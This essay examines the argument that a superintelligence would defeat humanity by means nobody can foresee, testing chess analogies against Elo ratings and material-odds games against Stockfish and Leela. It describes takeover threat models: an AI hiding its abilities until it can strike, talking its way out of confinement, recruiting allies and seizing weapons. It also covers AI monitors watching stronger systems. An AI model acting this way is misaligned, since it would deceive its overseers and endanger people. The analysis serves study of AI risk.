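# The argument that a superintelligence would win with technologies nobody can foresee

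## The claim, its origins and its premises

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence have long argued about what would happen if a machine far more capable than any person came into conflict with humanity. One answer is that the machine would win, probably with technology that nobody can describe beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought this answer to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their best guess that a superintelligence would come with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", much as the Aztecs were faced with guns.

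Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which technology a superintelligence would use to win. They call predicting the means a "hard call" and predicting humanity's defeat "a very easy call". An easy call is a forecast that can be made confidently even though the details behind it cannot be predicted. For example, anyone can predict that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn or which ones the buyer will pick, and that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to trace its molecules.

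Anyone can count the possible lottery tickets, and physicists can estimate how many more arrangements of molecules make up a melted ice cube than a frozen one. No comparable count exists for the ways a war with a superintelligence could go. So the examples show that a forecast can be firm without being detailed, but not whether this one is. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, yet complains that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. The book acknowledges that easy calls can fail, citing Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anybody would have expected to kill her.

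How much the claim asserts depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a reply to Bostrom, calls that definition provocative but fuzzy. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and is "smarter than humanity collectively", a phrase from their book quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the same year, adds economic, scientific and military capacities. This addition assumes too much, because a system that by definition surpasses humans in military capacity would beat them in a war, and the only question left is whether anyone could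 build it. The argument has more content if a superintelligence is defined only by its mental abilities, as a system that greatly exceeds the best humans, and human institutions, at almost every mental task, including research and strategy. It is then an open question whether such a system would also come to hold the stronger weapons.

Bostrom calls the winning position a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology or other means large enough "to achieve complete world domination". The advantage is relative to the opposition, and the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An AI that destroyed both humanity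 and itself would never have held a decisive strategic advantage, though humanity would still have lost.

### Origins of the idea

The idea that superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's recollection of trying to write about a human with an amplified mind. The editor John Campbell rejected the story, telling Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge (1993) generalized from this experience in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that science-fiction writers who seriously extrapolated technology now felt "an opaque wall across the future", because minds greater than human would soon be driving progress, and at that point "our models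 must be discarded". To explain how this would happen, Vinge drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and would be the last invention people need ever make.

The wall alone does not support a forecast of defeat, since a person who cannot see past it cannot see ruin there either. Vinge still made one prediction about what lies beyond it. Some people had proposed keeping a superhuman machine locked up, and Vinge asked them to imagine living under house arrest with masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. He had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom, though he did not say what the advice would be.

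Yudkowsky turned that kind of inference into a general principle in two blog posts of October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. A passenger in a strange city cannot predict the driver's turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, provided the driver wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the roads. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less confident about an able agent's exact actions but more confident about where they lead. Although the term is named after Vinge, the entry is much less pessimistic about prediction than he was, and it expressly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

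The argument takes its strategic vocabulary from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a machine might acquire, including technology research. Bostrom also compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate, according to the Oxford Martin School's page on the book, now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Benthall reduces this part of the book to the proposition that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to other intelligent systems will gain a decisive strategic advantage and determine the fate of the world. Benthall wrote to refute Bostrom but provisionally accepted this proposition as beyond the scope of the paper, and instead attacked the idea that a machine could rapidly make itself more intelligent.

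By 2025 similar reasoning had appeared in writing about rival states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", and suggest that a nation with sole possession of it might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", which would end deterrence. Most of the possible superweapons they list are specific, such as sensors that reveal submarines or defences that stop a retaliatory strike, and the "unknown unknowns" come last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, similarly puts bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology before technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.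 Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, mainly expect a superintelligence to use technologies that nobody has named.

Not everyone accepts that AI would bring such a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the "dominance" and "extinction" doctrines agree that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power but disagree about whether its makers could control it. Adherents of the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over much human work, but do not expect it to produce military technology that could let one actor prevail over all others.

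### Four premises, two arguments

Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. An observer can predict the success of a far abler agent without knowing its means.
2. Decisive technologies exist that nobody has yet discovered.
3. A superintelligence could find and build one of them in time.
4. Defenders could not counter it in time.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win, probably by means that nobody can now name. Writers reach this conclusion in two ways, and an objection that weakens one may not affect the other.

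The direct form uses only premise 1 and infers victory directly from ability. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who notes that chess programs running on a laptop beat any human and asks his audience to extend the idea. "The world is a larger chess board", he says, and people should expect to lose there too once machines make better moves on it. This argument does not depend on technology. A chess program often wins with moves that any club player would understand, and a superintelligence might likewise win by ordinary fraud or persuasion. The direct form therefore gives better support to the claim that the machine would win than to the claim that it would win with something unforeseeable.

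The argument also assumes that a winning strategy exists. No amount of intelligence will beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses, and Arbital accepts that unpredictable superhuman play may be impossible in a domain that is simple and closed enough. MIRI places the real world at the other extreme, with so many options that people could foresee a hundred new kinds of attack and have barely begun to list them. MIRI may well be right about the number of options, but that doesn't establish how many of them would defeat a civilisation that defends itself. This raises again the question of whether there are decisive technologies left to discover, which the direct form of the argument seemed to avoid.

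The itemised form argues for premises 2, 3 and 4 separately and relies on historical comparisons. MIRI expects a superintelligence to win through technological innovation, as a 21st-century military would against an 11th-century one. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing modern firepower. Both comparisons are good evidence that the earlier side had weapons left to discover. They give little evidence of how fast a newcomer could discover them, because the modern army arrives with a finished arsenal that whole societies took generations to develop.

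MIRI argues separately that a superintelligence would invent things quickly. It suggests picturing one, at minimum, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, so MIRI credits the machine with some two hundred years of scientific progress every week. It then concedes that new technologies need tests, and that a car that goes a hundred times faster does not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because the traffic and the time in the shop remain. MIRI's answer is that a very fast thinker would treat every project as engineers treat a space probe, planning at length and running simulations so that it needs few real trials, and would favour very small machinery, on which experiments go faster. This makes rapid invention more plausible, but the figure of two centuries a week then applies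 only to the machine's thinking, not to the technology it produces.

Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He doubted that superhuman intelligence was only a matter of speed, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Scientists with humanlike minds, however fast, would presumably surprise people with inventions they would have reached later on their own, but a mind of a different quality might produce some that people would never reach.

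Kraus grants that the methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe, such as better simulation and using the first experiments to build faster laboratories, could greatly speed up research. But he doubts that they would make it easy to invent something like a microscopic self-replicating factory, especially for a system only moderately beyond human ability. Some versions of premise 3 assume that pure thought can achieve a great deal. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI cites this as an example of overstating what intelligence alone can achieve.

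MIRI expects the defenders to get no warning, because the machine would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. The machine could also prepare several approaches at once, and only one would have to work. Kraus replies that by then the defenders might include billions of capable AI agents as well as billions of people, and that cheap language models could watch stronger systems for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. How fast the machine must invent depends on who is right, because slow work is enough if nobody notices it, but fast work may fail if people are already watching.

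The itemised form needs all three of its premises, so doubts about them compound. Someone who thinks it 90 per cent likely that undiscovered decisive technologies exist, 90 per cent likely that a superintelligence could then build one in time, and 90 per cent likely that defenders would then fail to counter it gets about 73 per cent for all three together. Having many approaches to choose from raises the individual probabilities, but they must still be multiplied. The direct form has no such chain, but it relies on a single judgement about how closely the world resembles a chessboard, which combines the same doubts without separating them.

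### What the claim does not include

MIRI treats an AI's motive for conflict and its ability to win as separate parts of its case, and a reader can accept one without the other. Quirk, for example, agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

An AI might also win with means that everyone already knows. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of roughly human ability could win because there would be so many of them. On his assumptions, the computing power that trained the first such system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a workforce equal to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and take control of military equipment. This argument neither depends on undiscovered decisive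 weapons nor shows whether they exist.

The weird technology that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind is something physical law always permitted, though nobody had understood that it did. They do not suppose that a superintelligence could break physical law. The online companion to *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the suspicion that they do among the objections the chapter answers.

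Sceptics reply that the laws of physics permit many things, and that a writer who doesn't have to specify a technology can credit it with any power. They ask for a concrete sequence of steps, each open to checking, by which an AI could gain a decisive advantage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and researchers at the RAND Corporation have made this objection in different ways.

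## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

People who expect a superintelligence to win tell sceptics who want to see the steps that the outcome can be predicted without them. A person can know that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, will beat them without knowing which moves it will play. Yudkowsky and Soares give this example in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online companion to their book. They write that they would have to play at least as well as the program to predict its moves, but that predicting the winner is easy.

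### Why a better player's moves are hard to predict

Arbital uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, to explain why it is hard to predict the moves of a better player. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, therefore cannot predict all of its moves. The programmers knew that it would try to win, but they could not foresee how, because they had built a program that was better at chess than they were.

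The argument rules out only perfect prediction. A club player can guess many of a strong program's moves. For example, a program that has just lost its queen will usually capture the other queen in return. The argument only requires that the weaker player fail to predict some of the moves that decide the game.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the same reasoning into an impossibility proof. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of such a system, even knowing its final goals.

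Yampolskiy's proof applies to people who predict by reasoning. Someone with an identical copy of Stockfish can find its next move by running the copy, without understanding chess. Yampolskiy also grants that people may predict a superintelligence's actions better than chance. His proof supports the claim that a superintelligence's methods would be hard to foresee, but not the claim that they would succeed, since it would apply equally to a superintelligence that lost every conflict for lack of resources.

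In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what a weak chess player can mean by calling Kasparov better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player would guess the same moves for both men, because the best they can do is name the best move they can see. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only their forecast of the result, in which they give him a higher probability of winning. That forecast can turn out wrong, so the belief expresses more than ignorance of how Kasparov will play.

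Arbital illustrates the point with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator estimates the probability that Deep Blue will play each legal move. A spectator who has no idea which of 20 legal moves is best might give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On every turn, the spectator has the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

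If Deep Blue makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength that the spectator missed, and Deep Blue's opponent should expect to do worse than before. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The forecast of the winner therefore comes from a separate belief, that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to wins, rather than from adding up forecasts of the moves. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need that belief, because it could work out every consequence of the rules. People can't, so they rely on what they know about the player.

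### Skill and statistics

Yudkowsky and Soares give three examples of easy predictions: a chess program will win, a lottery ticket will lose, and an ice cube will melt. All three predictions are about an endpoint and not the path to it, as Adler notes in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but people know the endpoints for different reasons.

The forecasts about the lottery and the ice cube are based on counting possible outcomes. A lottery in which players choose six numbers out of 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations. In both cases, as the book puts it, "we know where almost all paths lead". Chess is different because almost all the paths open to Stockfish are bad for it. If it picked legal moves at random, a beginner would soon beat it. It wins because it finds the rare sequences of moves that lead to victory.

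The substitution that produced RandomBlue separates the two kinds of forecast. A lottery ticket is still almost certain to lose if the organisers replace their machine with any other fair one, but replacing Stockfish's moves with random ones changes the forecast from a win to a loss. A reader commenting on *Seq Rerun: Belief in Intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, made a similar point with coins. Anybody can predict that about half of many fair tosses will come up heads without being able to predict any single toss, and the coin isn't intelligent. The reader concluded that the unpredictability of the individual steps is irrelevant.

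I think that is right about the lottery and the ice cube, where ignorance of the details can simply be averaged away.

We can predict that Stockfish will win because we know how skilled it is. Predicting that a superintelligence would win likewise requires independent evidence that it would choose well among the actions nobody can foresee, because the number of such actions is not in itself a reason to expect it to win.

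### What a chess rating records

For chess players that evidence takes the form of an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. The gap between two ratings, *d*, gives the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. A program rated 3700, roughly the level of the best engines, is 818 points ahead of a human rated 2882, the peak rating of former world champion Magnus Carlsen. Dividing 818 by 400 gives 2.045, and 10 to the power of −2.045 is about 0.009, so the program's expected score is 1/1.009, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the human would score about one point on average, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

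The formula only converts a rating gap into an expected score. The evidence is in the ratings, which come from recorded games. Players gain points when they score better than the formula predicted and lose points when they score worse. The figure of 0.99 is approximate, because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines and humans get theirs by playing other humans, so the two scales may not match exactly. This hardly matters, since a gap of only 400 points would still give the engine an expected score of 0.91.

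A record of whole games also reflects a player's weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish rates as winning because it has extra pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, does no better on them. Both engines still easily beat human players. The essay argues from this that an AI would not have to be better than people at everything to take over the world. Chess shows that a player can dominate despite blind spots, but without the engines' record against people, we wouldn't know that these particular blind spots don't matter.

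A superintelligence has no Elo rating for conflict with humanity because there are no games from which to estimate one. Anyone who applies the Elo formula must therefore assume a rating gap, and the result reflects that assumption. A gap of 818 points gives the superintelligence an expected score of 0.99, while a gap of 100 gives it 0.64.

### Which conditions carry over from chess

Besides the record, the chess forecast relies on a known aim, fixed rules and a game in which better play is possible. A conflict with a superintelligence would meet some of these conditions better than others.

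Yudkowsky says that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether the kind of goal-seeking that training and economic pressure favour would amount to a zealous drive to control the universe. Asking who would win a conflict sets that doubt aside, but what counts as winning still depends on what the machine wants. *Book Review*, a long online review that largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence would win in the sense that it "gets what it wants". A chess player wants to defeat the opponent, but a machine might want something that people could give up and survive, in which case its success would not ruin humanity.

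The rules of chess are fixed and fully known, so a surprising move can only reveal a consequence of them that the opponent overlooked. The laws of physics are presumably just as fixed, but people know them incompletely and know even less about how to apply them to bodies, economies and minds. A superintelligence might therefore use methods that people would not recognise as workable, just as someone from the 11th century could not tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would cool a house. But the superintelligence would also start with gaps in its knowledge, and it could fill some of them only by experiment.

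Whether better play is possible depends on the domain, and in noughts and crosses no strategy can beat a competent opponent. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, contrasts such games with rich domains, which offer too many possibilities for anyone to list the best strategies in advance. He adds that noughts and crosses stays simple only while the machine stays inside the game, because every game takes place in the real world, which is a rich domain. If the machine could turn its own circuits into a radio and reach the internet, it might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

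A domain with many possible strategies leaves room for surprising moves, but not always for a win. Chess is far too large for anyone to list its best strategies, yet the strongest engines draw many of their games with one another because neither makes mistakes that the other can exploit. Stockfish reliably beats people because human play falls far short of the best possible play. We can't infer from the size of a domain whether human defence against a superintelligence falls equally short. We would have to examine the defence itself.

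Greater intelligence does not help with some problems. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that an agent, however smart, should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Other problems have turned out to be easier to solve than people thought. *Book Review* recalls that many people called Yudkowsky crazy for saying that a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Google DeepMind then solved far more of the problem without a superintelligence. That is a success for his way of forecasting, but unlike a conflict, protein folding involves no opponent who adapts to prevent success.

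The aim can be granted for the sake of argument. The rules are fixed but only partly known, and better play is probably possible, though nobody knows how much better. There is no track record. Programs that beat people at chess, Go and quiz games partly substitute for one, and they show that machines can far exceed human skill at tasks with clear goals, but nobody has measured how well such results predict success in a conflict against a whole civilisation.

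### Can anyone predict an unknowable future?

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence would be unpredictable in some respects and predictable in others. Chess shows that this is not a contradiction, since a person can predict that a much stronger player will win without predicting the moves. A natural objection is that if a superintelligence is beyond human understanding, nobody can know that it would win. This has some force against Vinge, who wrote that people would have to discard their models of the future, but much less against Yudkowsky and Soares.

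Even Vinge's version drew criticism for giving up on prediction too early. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, called it ridiculous to claim that people can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since they can at least exclude what the laws of physics forbid. Bostrom suggested that people might predict a good deal from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence. Both kinds of knowledge are modest, and the laws of physics limit what a superintelligence could do as well as what people can say about it.

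A better version of the complaint is that the forecast is hard to check. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear next month. A spectator who expects Stockfish to win can watch its position improve and look up its earlier games. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a hostile superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can strike, so on their account the world might look much the same shortly before a defeat as it would if none were coming. Their forecast could still be true, but observers would have few chances to discover that it was false, which is a reason to hold it less firmly than a forecast about chess.

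### Does the definition guarantee victory?

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this definition merges understanding with acting and "builds their conclusion into their premise". An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without being able to clear the traffic.

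By the book's definition, as quoted in *Book Review*, a superintelligence far outdoes every human at nearly all kinds of prediction and steering, or at least at "those problems where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". The objection that the argument is circular would be decisive if "superintelligent" simply meant "able to beat humanity". The proviso about room for improvement avoids that circularity, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence would win, because conquering the world might be a problem with little room for improvement.

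In chess, too, saying that the better player will probably win is empty if "better" only means "the one who wins this game". The claim is informative because ratings from past games predict the results of future ones. For a superintelligence, we would have to predict success in a conflict from success at mental tasks, and people disagree about how well one predicts the other.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the EA Forum, argues that Bostrom shifts between three meanings of intelligence: the whole range of human mental abilities, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. It adds that a machine with only the last of these would not necessarily be good at manipulating people or doing scientific research. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also rejects the picture of AI climbing a single scale. It draws on the philosopher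 Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far surpass people in some areas and fall far below them in others. Both works suggest that it is risky to infer general power from a few spectacular abilities. Their objections apply less to a forecast about a system that exceeds people at almost every mental task, since such a system would have the missing abilities by definition. They still raise doubts about whether and when anyone will build one.

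Timothy B. Lee uses history to question whether even great intelligence brings power. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he notes that Enrico Fermi, Alan Turing and other scientists helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them gained significant political power. Their insights needed resources that only governments could mobilise, and the politicians stayed in charge. The example counts against a simple rule that the cleverest person wins, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Fermi and Turing were not trying to displace Roosevelt or Churchill, and they did not surpass them at politics, as a superintelligence presumably would.

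### Hidden information and unclear rules

Lee also thinks chess is a poor model for war. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. Generals do not know everything about the enemy, and battles seldom go as they planned. A reader commenting on Lee's article adds that it is fairly easy to tell who is ahead at any point in a chess game, but often not in biology. Lee infers that progress in the real world often depends on the time and resources needed to gain experience, which raw brainpower cannot replace.

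The better player still has an advantage when information is hidden. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professional poker players at a form of Texas hold'em, in which neither player can see the other's cards. But the match ran to 120,000 hands, because luck can easily decide a single hand or evening. Poker therefore supports half of Lee's objection, since hidden information makes the result of any one contest harder to predict, and a decisive conflict with a superintelligence would happen only once. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would try many approaches, so its chances would resemble those of a long match. That holds only if it can try again after failing.

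Reason goes further than Lee and claims that societies and markets are "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can find out what they will do much faster than by letting them run. If so, a superintelligence that tried to steer civilisation would face the same uncertainty as human planners. But Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who could predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible systems while ignoring the small details. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but thinks that AI could still improve substantially on human abilities. To win a conflict, an AI would not need to foresee every event, only to foresee more than its opponents do.

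Lee also expects people in a conflict with a rogue AI to have AI help, so the contest would be between the best AI and "humans advised by the second-best AI". He compares this to chess, where a person can get about even odds against an engine by running a copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. Good advisers would shrink the Elo gap, and at a gap of 100 points the weaker side has an expected score of 0.36. *Book Review* partly concedes this. It describes the single AI's large lead over its rivals as a hard step in the book's story of human extinction, and accepts that the story would look different if similarly capable minds opposed that AI. The advice would be worth having only if the advisers were loyal, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt, and nearly as capable as the AI they were meant to beat.

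The final difference Lee identifies between chess and war is that chess players start with equal forces, so even a small advantage in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far less than the governments and companies opposing it, more like a chess player missing some pieces.

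## Chess with pieces removed: how far skill makes up for fewer resources

Chess players have long given up a knight, a rook or even the queen at the start of games against much weaker opponents, a handicap called *material odds*. Such games offer a way to test, at least on a chessboard, Lee's objection in Understanding AI that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. If two players score equally when the stronger one starts without a rook, the rook makes up for the difference in their skill. Enough games with different pieces and opponents give a rough measure of how much skill it takes to make up for fewer resources.

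### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, looked for the handicap that would let an ordinary player beat Stockfish. titotal, a casual online player, was at a level equivalent to about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, while Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549. The Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played against it at the strongest setting on the chess site Lichess.

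Without its queen, Stockfish won only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, it won two games and lost two. When it played without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and needed about 30 more to win. When it played without a knight, titotal lost every game.

The winning method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. A pawn is usually counted as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A player facing an opponent without a queen starts with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30 per cent. Once both sides have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the player has 27 points against 18, an advantage of 50 per cent, and the stronger opponent has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helps less at first because it sits in the corner for much of the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had usually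 won back most of the material.

titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight were beside the point because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. "All I need is an extra queen", titotal answers. Miles's reasoning would also imply that Stockfish must beat an amateur without its queen, and it did not.

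That refutes the general rule, but how much the handicap mattered depended on the opponent. Scoring 90 per cent against Stockfish would normally take a rating of about 3900, so the queen seemed to be worth some 2,800 points to a player rated 1100. This is odd, because handicaps normally help weak players least. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who says an extra knight is worth around 1,000 points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder the extra piece away.

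The likely explanation is that Stockfish plays badly when it gives odds. It chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against perfect replies, so it doesn't favor the moves that would confuse an amateur. A human master in the same position would set traps and avoid exchanges.

### Programs trained to play without a piece

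Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, has since trained versions of its engine, called the Leela odds bots, to do the same. The bots train with pieces missing, and their play assumes that the opponent will make the mistakes of a strong human. Kaufman runs them on his home computers and tunes their settings. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that they avoid even exchanges because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

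The time limit matters a great deal in these games. A "3+2" game, in which each player has three minutes plus two seconds for every move, is called blitz, while games that last hours are called classical. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at 15+10, which the bot won easily. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had lost three such matches against grandmasters by a combined 10 games to 3, with 8 draws. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, then lost to Leela at both knight and rook odds. His result with the extra knight was still a good one. According to Kaufman, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent against the same version in 80 games, without a win.

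Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the most careful test. Nineteen strong players met at a Jerusalem club on 29 November 2025 to play Leela at a time control of 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Prize money for wins and draws encouraged the players to take the games seriously, and playing in one room ruled out cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer.

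Leela played 31 of the 38 games at rook odds, against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2166. It scored 22 points in those 31 games, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. In the 17 rook-odds games against opponents who were titled or rated at least 2150, it performed at a rating of 2417. FIDE awards its master title at 2300, the international master title at around 2400 and the grandmaster title at around 2500. Leela also won both of its games at knight odds, including one against the strongest player in the room.

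The humans who won at rook odds had to play almost perfectly. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by how much their moves worsen their position, according to Stockfish's evaluation. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

In March 2026 the project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games at queen-for-knight odds, in which Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, played at 3+0 and similar speeds. The organisers then allowed 3+1, which gives players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, won by 20 points to 14, having lost on his first day. The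 next best result at that speed was by the international master Felix Xie, who lost by 32 points to 25. A second challenge, at odds of two knights, opened on 21 March, and Kaufman expected only a player of about Xiong's strength to win it.

| Leela's handicap | Time limit | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3+2 | Nakamura | won 14–2 |
| Knight | 15+10 | Lenderman | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
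| Rook | 3+2 | Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | 90+30 | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for knight | 3+1 | Xiong | lost 14–20 |

After Jerusalem, the Leela Chess Zero project published new estimates of how much each handicap matters at the start of a game. If giving up the pawn in front of the king's bishop counts as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. On this view, the textbook values describe the endgame, when rooks have open lines to move along. The new values also help explain titotal's results. Titotal won half the games with an advantage of two bishops, but about 2 per cent with an advantage of a rook. Two bishops and a rook are worth 6 and 5 points by the textbook count, but 7 and 4 on the new scale.

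### What a missing queen costs

An earlier estimate shows how far off a reasonable guess could be. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, considered AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind revealed in 2017. The post rated AlphaZero at about 3500, valued a pawn at about 200 rating points, and concluded that without its queen the program would play at about 1500. That subtraction makes the queen worth ten pawns:

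3500 − (10 × 200) = 1500

A grandmaster rated 2500 should therefore "reliably crush" it.

In March 2025 Kaufman estimated how strong a human must be to break even with Leela at queen odds in 5+3 blitz. He expected a typical player rated FIDE 2300 to lose a match and a typical player rated 2400 to win one. The midpoint, 2350, is 850 points above the EA Forum post's estimate of 1500, the rating at which a player should score 50 points in 100 games. A player rated 1500 would score less than one point in 100 games against an opponent rated 2350.

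Part of the difference arises because AlphaZero learned by playing itself from the normal starting position, while Leela trained for games without a queen. The arithmetic was also too simple. With Kaufman's later value of 8 pawns for the queen, the same subtraction gives 1900. That figure still assumes a pawn is worth 200 points to every player, but Kaufman says a handicap is worth fewer points to weaker players.

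A rating only compares a player with others in the same pool, so the same strength gets different numbers on different scales. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance at 3+1 came to 2614 on FIDE's classical scale, 2582 on its blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. Kaufman also gave his break-even point for queen odds as a Lichess blitz rating of 2550. Comparing that number with the old 1500 would overstate the change by about 200 points.

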